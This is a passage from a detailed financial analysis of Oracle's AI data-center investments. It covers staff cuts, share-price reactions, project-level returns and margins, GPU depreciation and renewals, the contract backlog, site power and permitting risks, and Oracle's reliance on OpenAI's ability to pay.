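Oracle's research costs rose by $412 million in the year it said AI was letting it use smaller development teams, and more than half of the increase was for employees. Research costs started to fall in the spring, which fits Oracle's account, since savings often appear some time after a reorganization. But sales and marketing costs fell about three times as fast, and coding tools can't explain much of that drop.

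Oracle may also be using the tools to produce more software rather than to save money. Sicilia said in June that Oracle had delivered more than 1,000 AI agents across its applications in a year, CRN reported. It's hard to judge productivity from that count without knowing how many people built the agents or how much work the agents do.

The cash explanation has a different problem, which is that the savings are tiny compared with construction spending. In Q1 FY27, sales, research and consulting services together cost Oracle $389 million less than a year earlier. Capex that quarter was $28.5 billion, so the savings would have paid for a little over 1% of it. They were also smaller than the $505 million increase in Oracle's quarterly interest expense. Oracle may have saved on the staff who run its cloud too, but the growing cost of rent, power and equipment would hide those savings.

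Even if each of the 21,000 jobs had cost Oracle $150,000 a year, eliminating them would save only $3.2 billion a year, or about 13% of the FY26 cash shortfall. The actual savings are probably smaller, because nearly two thirds of Oracle's employees work outside the United States. Oracle also has to pay severance up front, so layoffs relieve a cash shortage slowly.

Cash may still have contributed to the cuts. A company short of money looks for savings everywhere, including ones too small to close the gap. A hiring freeze in the cloud division, the fastest-growing part of Oracle, is easier to explain by a need to limit spending than by better coding tools. But Oracle recorded $415 million of restructuring and related costs in the quarter to August 2025, months before it raised its FY26 capex forecast to $50 billion, so that increase can't have started the cuts.

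Oracle was most likely moving money from slower products to its cloud, with AI making some of the cuts easier and the cost of the data centers making them more urgent. The published figures don't show how many of the 21,000 jobs were cut for each reason. The cuts are poor evidence that the data centers are failing, because a company might make the same cuts to pay for a good investment.

The job cuts matter for how we read Oracle's later profits. Operating income rose by $2.45 billion, or 57%, in Q1 FY27. Higher gross profit contributed about $1.57 billion of the increase. The other $0.88 billion came from lower operating costs, including sales, research, restructuring and the declining charge for past acquisitions, so the data centers don't account for the whole increase.

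### How investors and analysts reacted

Stock investors liked the March results. Barchart recorded an immediate rise of 8.2%, to $162.39, and Asianet Newsable put the gain in extended trading at 8.7%. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote that Oracle was "step by step" disproving the bears, investors who expected the shares to fall. He thought the results would be a relief to the whole technology sector. Jim Cramer, who hosts a CNBC stock-picking show, was also enthusiastic.

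Ives had good reason to be pleased, because Oracle had beaten forecasts for revenue and profit and raised its revenue forecast for FY27. Most of the doubters, however, were worried about whether the revenue would be worth what it cost. The results only settled doubts about whether Oracle could find customers and build fast enough to serve them.

The hedge fund manager Eric Jackson argued more broadly that AI reduces the long-term value of companies that sell software subscriptions while demand for computing power and data centers explodes, so Oracle was right to become an infrastructure company. He also thought contracts in which customers help pay for equipment had eased the worry about cash. He said infrastructure "wins every technological revolution," but infrastructure can be indispensable to its users and still lose money for the people who built it, as happened to shareholders of Global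 Crossing, a fiber-optic network company that went bankrupt in 2002.

In June Oracle again beat forecasts for revenue and profit, but its shares fell 9% in late trading after it announced plans to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, SiliconANGLE reported. Half of this was a share sale that investors already knew about. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, thought Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket" and was also worried about its capital spending. But she expected the margins on its cloud infrastructure to improve as new data centers opened, because she thought Oracle's engineers were good at running them efficiently.

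The shares then fell much further, and by late October they were about 60% below their level at Oracle's investor meeting a year earlier, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). On 28 October they rose almost 11% after Oracle forecast that its free cash flow would recover sooner than investors had expected. The analyst Anurag Rana said the plan could ease fears that capital spending would stay high beyond the next two years. Even after that rise, the shares were worth less than half their October 2025 price.

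| Event in 2026 | Immediate move in the shares | Change since the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 FY26 results, 10 March | Up about 9% | Down 23% |
| Q4 FY26 results, 10 June | Down 9% | Up 3% after the fall |
| Investor meeting, 28 October | Up 11% | Down about a third before the rise |

### Why the share price is weak evidence

A share price depends on what investors expected beforehand as well as on what they have since learned, so a 60% fall doesn't by itself show that they think the data centers are a bad investment. Suppose investors expect a project to return 25% a year, and then decide that 15% is more realistic. The shares will probably fall, but if the money costs 9% a year, the project is still well worth building. Investors may have paid too much for Oracle's shares in the autumn of 2025, when the backlog had just more than tripled.

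The shares are also a claim on what the whole of Oracle earns after paying interest on its debt. Their price therefore moves with interest rates, the general mood about AI, and fears that AI will replace packaged software. Any of these could lower the price even if every data center performed exactly as planned.

The share price doesn't appear to have tracked the business closely during 2026 either. Across the March, June and September reports, cloud infrastructure revenue growth rose from 84% to 93% and then 121%, and the backlog rose from $553 billion to $664 billion. Over roughly the same period, the shares recovered all of their losses for the year and then lost a third of their January value. These swings weren't necessarily irrational, because the value of long-term contracts can change quickly if investors lose confidence in a customer. But investors were still guessing at returns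 that nobody outside Oracle could yet measure.

A low share price can still make the projects harder to finance. Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares in the quarter to August. At $162, the price after the March results, raising that amount takes about 123 million shares. At half that price it takes twice as many, which leaves each existing share with a smaller part of whatever the data centers earn.

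## Does a finished AI data center earn enough?

In October 2025, Oracle gave investors a worked example of a large AI project. With a few assumptions, we can use it to estimate the return Moerdler asked about.

### Margins in different parts of the cloud

Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, divided Oracle's cloud infrastructure into four businesses:

| Business | Gross margin | Growth in the year to Q1 FY26 |
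|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (mainly databases and business systems) | 65% to 80% | 33% |
| Distributed cloud (a complete Oracle cloud on the customer's premises) | 40% to 60% | 77% |
| Cloud natives (software companies that run their products on rented servers) | 40% to 60% | 49% |
| AI infrastructure | 30% to 40% | 117% |

AI infrastructure had the lowest margin and was growing fastest, so the average margin was bound to fall even if every business kept its own margin steady. In *Oracle*, a note for the research firm CreditSights, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) thought the ranges were better than expected. The figures from the March call fit those ranges reasonably well: 32% on the AI capacity delivered in Q3 FY26, and 60% to 80% on the databases Oracle runs inside other companies' clouds.

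A low-margin business can still be a good investment. A supermarket can do well while keeping a few cents of each dollar of sales because it sells most of its stock within weeks and can then spend the money on more stock. Oracle, by contrast, puts billions of dollars into a data center and waits years to get the money back.

### The $60 billion example

In Magouyrk's example to investors, a customer wants about a gigawatt of GPUs and signs a six-year contract at $10 billion a year, according to TheFly's transcript. Oracle spends $570 million before the customer starts paying, then has costs of $6.4 billion a year, for a total of $39 billion by the end of the contract. That leaves $21 billion of the $60 billion in revenue, which is an average of $3.5 billion a year and a gross margin of 35%.

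The return depends on how much Oracle has to invest at the start. Oracle split the $39 billion between computing equipment and the site (land, building and power), with 65% for one and 35% for the other. We assume the 65% is for equipment, which comes to about $25 billion. The site costs about $2.2 billion a year. The $570 million start-up cost is about three months of that, which fits Kehring's account of leases that begin when a building is ready.

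Once the data center is running, Oracle collects $10 billion a year and pays $2.2 billion for the site, leaving about $7.8 billion in cash. Depreciation on the equipment reduces yearly profit by $4.2 billion, but Oracle has already spent that cash. It recovers its initial $25.6 billion in about 40 months, and the cash left after site payments from then on is gain.

This works out to a return of about 20% a year before interest, tax, and research and sales costs. In other words, if Oracle put $25.6 billion into a savings account paying that rate and withdrew $7.8 billion at the end of each year, the account would be empty after six years.

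If Oracle borrows the $25 billion at an illustrative 6% and repays it in equal installments over the six years, it pays about $5.3 billion in interest and keeps $15.8 billion of the $21 billion profit. Its average yearly profit falls from 14% of the equipment's cost to 10.5%. Both percentages are lower than 20% because each year's profit is measured against the full original cost, even after Oracle has recovered much of it.

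So the project is a good one on Oracle's assumptions. It is less good if the GPUs stop earning early:

| How long the GPUs earn | Gross profit | Profit after interest at 6% | Yearly return before interest and tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $5.5 billion | $1.7 billion | 8% |
| 5 years | $13.2 billion | $8.7 billion | 16% |
| 6 years, as in Oracle's example | $21.0 billion | $15.8 billion | 20% |
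| 8 years, the last two at half price | $26.5 billion | $21.3 billion | 22% |
| 8 years at full price | $36.5 billion | $31.3 billion | 25% |

(The table assumes that Oracle stops paying for the site when the GPUs stop earning, and that it repays the loan over the life of the chips or six years, whichever is shorter.)

Shortening the chips' life by two years lowers the return much more than extending it by two years raises it. Oracle needs more than three years of payments to recover its outlay, so a four-year life leaves only a few months of profit. Income in years seven and eight adds less to the yearly return because it arrives late, and the rent on old chips will probably have fallen by then.

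The contract protects Oracle from part of this risk, because the customer still owes $10 billion a year for the old chips even if a much better one appears in the third year. The four-year case would happen only if the chips broke down, or if the customer stopped paying when nobody else wanted the chips.

### How much does a gigawatt cost?

The $25 billion per gigawatt is the least reliable number in this calculation. In the five quarters to August 2026, Oracle spent about $84 billion on capex and delivered a little over 2 gigawatts, or roughly $41 billion per gigawatt. The real cost is lower, because the $84 billion also covers equipment for Oracle's ordinary cloud and machines not yet installed. But it would be as low as $25 billion only if those two categories made up about 40% of the spending.

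A more expensive gigawatt is fine if customers pay proportionally more. If the equipment cost $35 billion and the customer still paid $10 billion a year, the gross margin would fall to 18% and the return to about 8%. The 32% margin Oracle gave in March suggests its prices have mostly kept up with its costs.

Oracle also has some protection against rising prices for memory and other parts. Magouyrk said in June that Oracle offers a fixed price only when it knows what it will pay for power, space, staff and components. Otherwise, the price moves with those costs under the contract, according to Moomoo's transcript. In September he said components had become more expensive, Oracle was charging more, and he still expected the margins he had promised a year earlier.

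Contracts in which the customer brings its own GPUs are another example of why margin is a poor measure of return. If the customer bought the $25 billion of equipment for the same gigawatt, Oracle would pay only for the site. At a 35% margin, it would charge about $3.4 billion a year and keep $1.2 billion. This is a third of the profit in the original example at the same margin, but with hardly any of Oracle's money tied up. Maxson said in June that returns on such contracts would be higher, which is almost certainly right. But each gigawatt would also earn less profit, so Oracle would have to build many more gigawatts to earn the same amount.

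### The return in the high 20s

Maxson's June forecast of a return on invested capital in the high-20% range sounds better than the 20% we calculated, but the difference comes from how she measures it. Her formula, which a second transcript, *Oracle Q4 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026), gives in nearly the same words, is:

(yearly operating profit after tax + yearly depreciation) ÷ total capex on the project

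In a normal year, the project in the $60 billion example makes $3.6 billion before tax, or about $2.9 billion after tax at 20%. Adding $4.2 billion of depreciation gives $7.1 billion, which is 28% of $25 billion. This closely matches Maxson's figure, so she probably had a project much like Magouyrk's in mind. The match also suggests that her calculation includes little or nothing for research and sales, though other inputs could produce the same answer.

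By adding depreciation, Maxson overstates the return, because she counts the recovery of Oracle's original outlay as part of it. Without depreciation, the return on invested capital in this example is about 12%. A project that made no profit over six years would still show a 17% return under her formula, since Oracle would get back a sixth of its money each year.

Her measure shows how quickly cash comes back, but we can't compare 28% with a 6% interest rate. It is fairer to compare the savings-account return after tax, about 17% a year, which is still well above what most companies pay for capital.

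Her forecast also leaves out delays, because it covers only projects in a "steady state". Suppose Oracle has bought all the equipment and is paying for the site, but the customer starts paying six months late. The steady-state return is still 28%, because the later years don't change, but the pre-tax return over the whole project drops from 20% to 16%.

Oracle seems to be getting better at avoiding such delays. In September Magouyrk said customers at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, were now accepting new systems within 24 hours, according to Stock Alarm. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings there. But Abilene is its most advanced large site, and Oracle had not yet delivered anything at four of its other largest sites.

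Because the forecast is "at the project level", it also leaves out costs that Oracle can't assign to a single data center, including much of its research, sales and administration. Maxson argued in September that infrastructure needs far less of this spending than software does, partly because it can use research that Oracle has already paid for. She is probably right that the extra cost is small. If overhead took 5% of each project's revenue, the return before tax would fall from 20% to about 18%.

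A project-level figure also describes a project that goes as planned. Oracle's investors own all of its projects, and they'll earn less than 17% if enough of those projects are delayed or lose their customers.

### The report of a 14% margin

Before the October meeting, the technology news site The Information reported much worse figures for Oracle's rentals of NVIDIA servers. The rentals had brought in about $900 million in the quarter to August 2025 and earned a gross profit of $125 million, a margin of 14%. Fortune described the 14% as the recent margin on some of Oracle's AI cloud arrangements.

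If the $60 billion project earned a 14% margin over its whole life, with the same revenue and equipment, its return before tax would be about 9%. Oracle could cover a 6% loan from that but would have little left for overhead, tax and shareholders. With a 32% margin, the return would be about 19%.

At the October meeting, Magouyrk said the margin in his $60 billion example was typical even of Oracle's largest customers, Fortune reported. The 35% margin includes the start-up cost, but he argued that a company building ten or twenty such projects at once incurs many start-up costs before the matching revenue arrives. He made the same argument in March, using the four halls as his example.

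The figures support Oracle's explanation. On $900 million of revenue, the difference between a 35% margin and a 14% margin is about $190 million. The start-up cost for one gigawatt in Oracle's example is $570 million, so preparing a third of a gigawatt would be enough to explain the gap. Anurag Rana of Bloomberg Intelligence also thought the low margin might be temporary, since the business was still new and its profit was likely to improve.

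But Oracle would have the same 14% margin if it had priced its early contracts too low. A margin that rises as sites fill up would be evidence against that explanation. Oracle's 32% from March doesn't show such a rise, because it was the expected margin on capacity delivered that quarter, while The Information's figure covered the whole rental business. The business as a whole could still earn much less than 32%.

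### What the company's accounts show

We can also check Oracle's margins against its company-wide accounts. In its March release, Oracle (2026) reported that cloud and software costs had risen to 28% of revenue, from 20% a year earlier. They reached 33% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

Some of this increase comes from the changing mix of products. Cloud infrastructure supplied 19% of Oracle's revenue in Q3 FY25, 28% in Q3 FY26 and 38% in Q1 FY27. To see whether the infrastructure business itself was doing better or worse, we can compare its extra revenue with the company's extra costs:

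| Change from a year earlier | Q3 FY26 | Q1 FY27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | +$2.2 billion | +$4.0 billion |
| Direct costs of the whole company | +$1.9 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| Left from each extra dollar of infrastructure revenue | about 15 cents | about 30 cents |

The calculation is crude because it assigns all of the extra direct costs to infrastructure, including some that belong to applications. But infrastructure revenue also includes high-margin databases, so AI alone probably had a lower margin than these figures suggest. Oracle was therefore earning well below 32% on its new AI revenue in March.

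Start-up costs explain some of the gap. At the rate in Oracle's example, preparing the 400 megawatts delivered in Q3 FY26 would cost about $230 million, or 10 cents per dollar of extra infrastructure revenue. The rest could come from slow installation, thin margins on older contracts, or spending on the ordinary cloud.

The improvement since then is good evidence for Oracle's account. Oracle delivered about twice as much capacity in Q1 FY27, so its start-up costs were presumably higher, but it kept more of each new dollar of revenue, as expected if earlier sites were filling up and starting to pay off. But job cuts may also have helped, if they lowered staff costs in its cloud and support teams, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

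DiFucci asked in September whether gross margins would keep falling. Maxson said investors could reasonably expect them to flatten over the next couple of years as Oracle finishes the ramp-up, though she wouldn't give a forecast. She preferred the operating margin, which counts research, sales and administration as well as direct costs. On a non-GAAP basis it was 42% in Q1 FY27, about the same as a year earlier.

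The operating margin is also close to its level before the building boom. Figures in *Oracle Financial Analyst Meeting* (Kehring, 2025) put it at about 42% in FY23 and 44% in FY25. It has held up both because infrastructure needs less research and selling than software and because Oracle cut costs elsewhere.

The operating margin has the same weakness as the gross margin, however. It doesn't count interest or the amount of money invested.

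In October 2026, Oracle (2026) set a target of at least $225 billion in revenue for FY30, with a non-GAAP operating margin of 40% or more. We can check how much this target depends on AI margins. Chalfin and Pugh calculated that under Oracle's earlier plan, infrastructure would bring in $166 billion by then, or about 74% of revenue. Magouyrk's plan included $20 billion from databases and related data services, which we'll count as infrastructure revenue.

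If those databases earned a gross margin of 70%, the rest of infrastructure 35%, and the rest of Oracle 80%, the company's gross profit would be about $112 billion. Meeting its target of $90 billion in operating profit would leave $22 billion for research, sales and administration, compared with roughly $15 billion in FY26, which is demanding but possible. If the rest of infrastructure earned only 25%, less than $8 billion would be left, and Oracle spent $10.3 billion on research alone in FY26. So Oracle can't easily reach its profit target unless AI contracts earn about what it has promised.

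### How many years will a GPU earn?

Every margin above depends on how many years Oracle expects its equipment to last. At the start of FY25, Oracle lengthened the accounting life of its servers from five years to six, which lowered the depreciation it records each year.

The depreciation period has a large effect on the reported profit from GPUs. In the $60 billion example, once the customer is paying, the gross margin is 36% if Oracle spreads the cost of the equipment over six years, 15% over four years and 46% over eight. The payments and the cash costs are the same in each case.

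Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were depreciating their chips too slowly. He said NVIDIA was releasing new products every two or three years, so spreading the chips' cost over five or six years made profits look too high. He estimated that the practice would overstate Oracle's earnings by about 27% by 2028.

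Oracle's spending shows how he could arrive at a number that large. SiliconANGLE reported that Oracle's depreciation almost doubled in FY26, to $7.6 billion. Capex that year was $55.7 billion. If all of that capex had gone into servers, annual depreciation on them would be $9.3 billion if they were written off over six years, or $13.9 billion over four. The shorter schedule would add $4.6 billion a year, compared with the $20.6 billion in operating income that Oracle (2026) reported for FY26.

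Changing the number of years over which Oracle writes off its chips doesn't change how much cash they bring in. If Oracle writes off a GPU over six years and rents it out for eight, its profits are too low at first and too high later. If the chip stops earning after four years, Oracle has to record the remaining cost as a loss. Burry's criticism therefore matters most if the chips lose their value early. The release of a new product every two years doesn't prove that they will, because customers may keep renting older chips.

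Oracle has since published some evidence on what happens to old chips. In the quarter to May 2026, between 30,000 and 35,000 of its GPUs came up for renewal across 59 customers (the two transcripts differ on the number of GPUs). Just under half of the customers renewed, but they accounted for 92% of the GPUs. Oracle had already sold most of the remaining GPUs to other customers by the end of the quarter.

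The September figures were stronger. Magouyrk said that the GPU capacity that came up for renewal in Q1 FY27 was renewed or resold for 20% more than under the previous contracts, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Utilization across all of Oracle's GPUs was 97.9%, up from 97.5% in the previous quarter.

In the summer of 2026, customers were still paying for four-year-old GPUs, and at higher prices than before, which people worried about depreciation would not have predicted. This is evidence against the view that GPUs become worthless after two or three years. The chips had gone into service by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and several better generations have appeared since.

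The 20% premium compares the new price with the previous contract. If a customer first rented a GPU for $100 and later renewed at $50, a 20% premium the next time brings the price to $60. Oracle didn't publish the original prices, so the old chips may still be earning much less than when they were new. The figure also covers only GPUs that lasted until renewal, and doesn't show how many had failed.

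The utilization figure shows that Oracle had few idle GPUs. It doesn't show what customers paid for the ones in use, and a company can lose money even when its data centers are full.

The bigger problem is that Oracle made these renewals during a shortage. In June Magouyrk said demand was still "massively higher than supply," and customers who can't get the newest chips will pay well for old ones. GPUs that Oracle delivers in 2026 on six-year contracts won't come up for renewal until 2032. Oracle and its competitors are building as fast as they can, and Moerdler asked in June what the new capacity would do to Oracle's renewals and margins. Magouyrk said he expected good service to keep customers, and that Oracle could raise its margins by becoming more efficient. Neither would fully protect Oracle if prices fell across the market.

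The quantities will be much larger too. In Q1 FY27 Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene, about four times as many as came up for renewal across the company in the previous quarter. To find new tenants for those older GPUs, Oracle dealt with dozens of customers who each needed a modest number. When a one-gigawatt contract ends, Oracle may need to rent out several hundred thousand GPUs at once.

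When electricity is scarce, Oracle may also earn more by replacing a chip that still works, if a newer one can do several times as much computing with the same power. An old GPU is therefore most valuable when chips are scarce and power is plentiful, but Magouyrk said in September that the industry's main constraint had moved from chips to power generation and data centers.

The renewals make a six-year life look reasonable, though most of the evidence comes from chips that are only four years old or somewhat older. There is less evidence for years seven and eight, but the example returns 20% without them. Those two extra years at half price would raise the return to 22%, while losing the last two years of the contract would cut it to 8%. A customer who stops paying in 2030 would therefore hurt Oracle much more than a weak market for used GPUs in 2032.

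## Will the contracted revenue arrive?

The $60 billion example works only if the data center opens on time and the customer pays for six years. By September 2026 Oracle had a backlog of $664 billion, and most of it depends on the same two conditions.

### From signature to revenue

Suppose a customer signs that six-year contract for a gigawatt at $10 billion a year. Oracle's backlog rises by $60 billion that day, but its revenue doesn't change. A developer needs a site with permits and enough electricity, and must then put up the buildings. Next, Oracle installs the servers and the customer tests them. Oracle starts to recognize revenue only when the service is available to the customer.

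From then on, according to its annual report, Oracle recognizes subscription revenue evenly over the contract and usage-based revenue as the customer uses the service. With the whole gigawatt running on a subscription, about $833 million a month would move from the backlog to revenue. But large sites open in stages. If this one opened in four equal parts, three months apart, it would bring in $6.25 billion in the year after the first part opened, instead of $10 billion.

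Trouble at the start of this process is slow to fix but costs Oracle fairly little, because it doesn't pay rent on a building until it's ready. Oracle leases nearly all of its roughly 181 data-center locations, so it depends on other companies to get permits, arrange power, raise money and finish the buildings. Any of them can fail, and a local government can refuse a permit or stop data-center construction altogether.

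Delays cost more once the building is finished and the rent begins. Oracle warns that it could also owe customers penalties in some cases if a critical component arrives late at that stage. Customer acceptance, the last step before revenue, has recently gone well at least at Abilene, where the customer was accepting new systems within a day.

Then the customer has to pay, usually within 30 days of the invoice. Oracle's losses on unpaid bills were immaterial in each of the last three fiscal years. That is a good record, but it comes mostly from billing banks, governments and ordinary companies, before the largest AI contracts had produced much revenue.

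Customers can't easily cancel their contracts with Oracle, which generally give them no right to return a service once it has been delivered. Accounting rules also exclude from the backlog any revenue that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. The $664 billion backlog is therefore much firmer than a sales forecast. But the exact terms on which the largest customers could leave aren't public, and neither are their rights if Oracle delivers a site a year late.

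An enforceable contract is also worth less if the customer runs out of money. Oracle says that some customers may have a lot of debt, and that its data-center leases typically differ in length from its customer contracts. If a large customer stopped paying, Oracle could owe rent for years on space it couldn't fill.

### The backlog after March

Oracle's backlog kept growing after the March call, and its cloud infrastructure revenue grew much faster:

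| Quarter ended | Backlog | Change in the quarter | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $553 billion | +$29 billion | $4.9 billion | 84% |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | +$85 billion | $5.8 billion | 93% |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | +$26 billion | $7.4 billion | 121% |

Customers kept signing contracts in the summer, even though the backlog rose by only $26 billion. Oracle also recognized $19.3 billion of revenue that quarter, so it must have added roughly $45 billion of new business, more than $30 billion of it from AI contracts. According to Stock Alarm, Maxson said on the September call that the new contracts wouldn't affect revenue until FY28 or later.

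At that quarter's rate of revenue, Oracle would need more than eight years to work through the backlog. It expects to go much faster. The schedule in its annual report is already less distant than the one it published in the autumn of 2025:

| When Oracle expected to recognize the revenue | Backlog at end of August 2025 | Backlog at end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 10%, or $46 billion | 12%, or $77 billion |
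| Months 13 to 36 | 25%, or $114 billion | 34%, or $217 billion |
| Months 37 to 60 | 34%, or $155 billion | 34%, or $217 billion |
| After five years | 31%, or $141 billion | 20%, or $128 billion |

The amount of backlog due to become revenue within three years rose from about $160 billion to $293 billion in nine months. In September Maxson said around half of the backlog would become revenue within 36 months, which comes to about $332 billion. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) put the share due within a year at 13%, or $86 billion.

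Oracle has to average almost $28 billion a quarter from contracts it has already signed to recognize $332 billion in three years. Its total revenue has never reached $20 billion in a quarter. These schedules are Oracle's own expectations, and they assume that the data centers open roughly on time.

So far, revenue has kept up with the plan. Oracle (2025) told investors that October to expect cloud infrastructure revenue of $34 billion in FY27, $77 billion in FY28, $129 billion in FY29 and $166 billion in FY30. The company now forecasts at least $90 billion of total revenue for FY27. If its other businesses keep growing or shrinking at their recent rates, they will supply about $51 billion of that. Infrastructure would have to bring in the other $39 billion, which is $5 billion more than in the October plan.

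FY27 revenue is also mostly under contract. In May, Oracle expected to recognize $77 billion of contracted revenue within 12 months, which is about 85% of the $90 billion. FY28 is a harder test because infrastructure revenue would have to roughly double in one year.

### The 850 megawatts

Oracle delivered 850 megawatts over the summer, equal to 73% of its deliveries in all of FY26, and that capacity contained more than 300,000 GPUs, according to Oracle. The Stock Alarm transcript has "3 thousand GPUs", which must be a misprint. At that count, each chip would need about 280 kilowatts, enough for a couple of hundred American homes. Abilene alone also received 131,000 GPUs that quarter. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on the call for a Chinese financial news site, also gives more than 300,000.

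The delivery figures fit the revenue figures reasonably well. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, 850 megawatts should eventually earn about $2.1 billion a quarter. Infrastructure revenue rose by $1.6 billion in the quarter to August, but many of the new machines ran for only part of that period.

At the same price, if Oracle delivered 850 megawatts every quarter through FY27 and FY28, its revenue from AI capacity would rise by about $34 billion in FY28. The October plan requires an increase of $38 billion from the $39 billion we estimated for FY27, though ordinary cloud services and databases can supply some of it. So to meet the plan, Oracle has to keep repeating its record quarter for almost two years. It would have to deliver even more if many customers supplied their own GPUs, since those contracts bring in less revenue per gigawatt.

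Abilene can't support that pace for long. Oracle has delivered six buildings there with 618 megawatts of capacity, 75% of the campus total, which leaves about 200 megawatts. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the site, which shows that Oracle can build a very large AI data center that works. The next question is whether it can build them at several sites at once.

Shackleford, also in Texas, is next. Magouyrk said in September that it was progressing well and that Oracle would deliver its first systems with NVIDIA's new Vera chips in the quarter ending in November. Oracle also has large sites in Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin, none of which had delivered capacity by the end of August.

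### New Mexico and Wisconsin

Panigrahi asked on the September call about possible delays at the New Mexico and Wisconsin sites. Each is planned at around a gigawatt, and the uncertainty at both is mostly about power.

In New Mexico, Oracle intends to generate electricity on site with Bloom Energy fuel cells, which run on natural gas but use a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The cells release some emissions, so the project needs an air permit, and it was still going through the permitting process in September. Magouyrk said that fuel cells have very low emissions and use very little water compared with other on-site power sources. He was confident that Oracle could work with regulators and residents in Doña Ana County.

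The Wisconsin site will get its power from the grid. Oracle was working with the state's Public Service Commission, the transmission company ATC and the utility We Energies, and Magouyrk said they were "constantly evolving" parts of the plan for designing and delivering the power supply.

He said construction was on track in both states. This is only moderately reassuring, because a finished data center can't earn revenue without electricity. It would have been more useful to know when Oracle expected the New Mexico permit and how much power Wisconsin could supply on opening day.

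Magouyrk also said that neither site would affect Oracle's revenue or earnings forecasts for FY27. That is easy to believe, since Oracle had just delivered 850 megawatts without them. He added that large sites open over many quarters and that some were ahead of schedule. He called a plan that relies on every delivery arriving on time "a bad plan," and Oracle keeps backup options in case something goes wrong.

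The delays would matter more in FY28 and FY29. If both sites opened six months late, about $10 billion of revenue would be delayed, assuming 2 gigawatts at the usual price. Oracle would probably still collect most of it at the end of the contracts. But $10 billion is 13% of the infrastructure revenue planned for FY28, and the backup sites would have to be very large to replace it.

### One customer and about half the backlog

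Oracle's reliance on OpenAI for so much of the revenue is a bigger risk than any single site. Chalfin and Pugh's *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* (2025) puts OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion, and GuruFocus' *Oracle Secures $300B OpenAI Deal, Boosting Cloud Backlog* gives the term as five years. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's total revenue in FY26.

OpenAI accounts for around half of Oracle's backlog. A $300 billion contract would be 45% of the September backlog. SiliconANGLE reported that Bank of America analysts put OpenAI's share at more than 50% in June, which implies at least $319 billion. Oracle and OpenAI may have signed other contracts, or the bank may have counted differently.

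OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog was larger in September 2025, when its $300 billion was about two thirds of the $455 billion that Oracle reported. Since then Oracle has signed many other customers, including Meta, which agreed to a $20 billion deal, according to Reuters (2025). ERP Today's *Oracle’s Q4 2026 Earnings Call* reported that four customers signed for more than $8 billion each in the quarter to May 2026. Without OpenAI, Oracle would still have a backlog of roughly $330 billion to $360 billion, more than twice what it had in May 2025.

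Very little of the OpenAI money has arrived yet. Oracle says no customer supplied 10% or more of its revenue in FY26, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7 billion. That revenue has to grow at least ninefold to average $60 billion a year. OpenAI doesn't owe the full amount now and has some time to find the money, because Oracle can recognize revenue only on capacity it has made available. The bills will grow as the sites open.

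### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly. It was $13 billion in 2025 (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). New models, lower prices and AI agents helped.

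OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders said that customers hadn't increased their spending and that the new GPT-6.2 model had made a disappointing start.

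OpenAI fell about 20% short of what it had hoped for. Landymore applies that figure to annualized revenue, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) applies it to the quarter's performance.

Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. OpenAI's version combines subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, so it depends partly on judgment. In October some investors had been using a figure of $70 billion, which Mark corrected to roughly $50 billion.

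Two flat months aren't much evidence about a five-year contract. OpenAI also had a slower period before its strong third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But OpenAI can't sustain many more of these pauses, because its costs far exceed its revenue. Landymore wrote that it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, so it spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue. In 2025 it spent $34 billion, or about $2.60 per dollar of revenue. The ratio has improved slightly, but the loss in dollars is far larger. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability."

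Oracle also has to share OpenAI's money with other suppliers. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's total computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, three and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue a year later. The total may well have changed since, but OpenAI could never have paid it out of its existing sales.

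If OpenAI spent half of its revenue on computing and paid half of that to Oracle, it would need revenue of $240 billion a year to cover a $60 billion annual bill, almost five times its level in November. OpenAI nearly tripled its revenue in a year and could get there by the end of the decade, but it would have to keep growing very quickly from a much larger base.

Until then, OpenAI needs investors to cover the difference. It reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, selling a little over 4% of the company each year would cover losses of $13.5 billion a quarter. It may need less cash than that, because its operating loss includes non-cash costs such as stock pay. But the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

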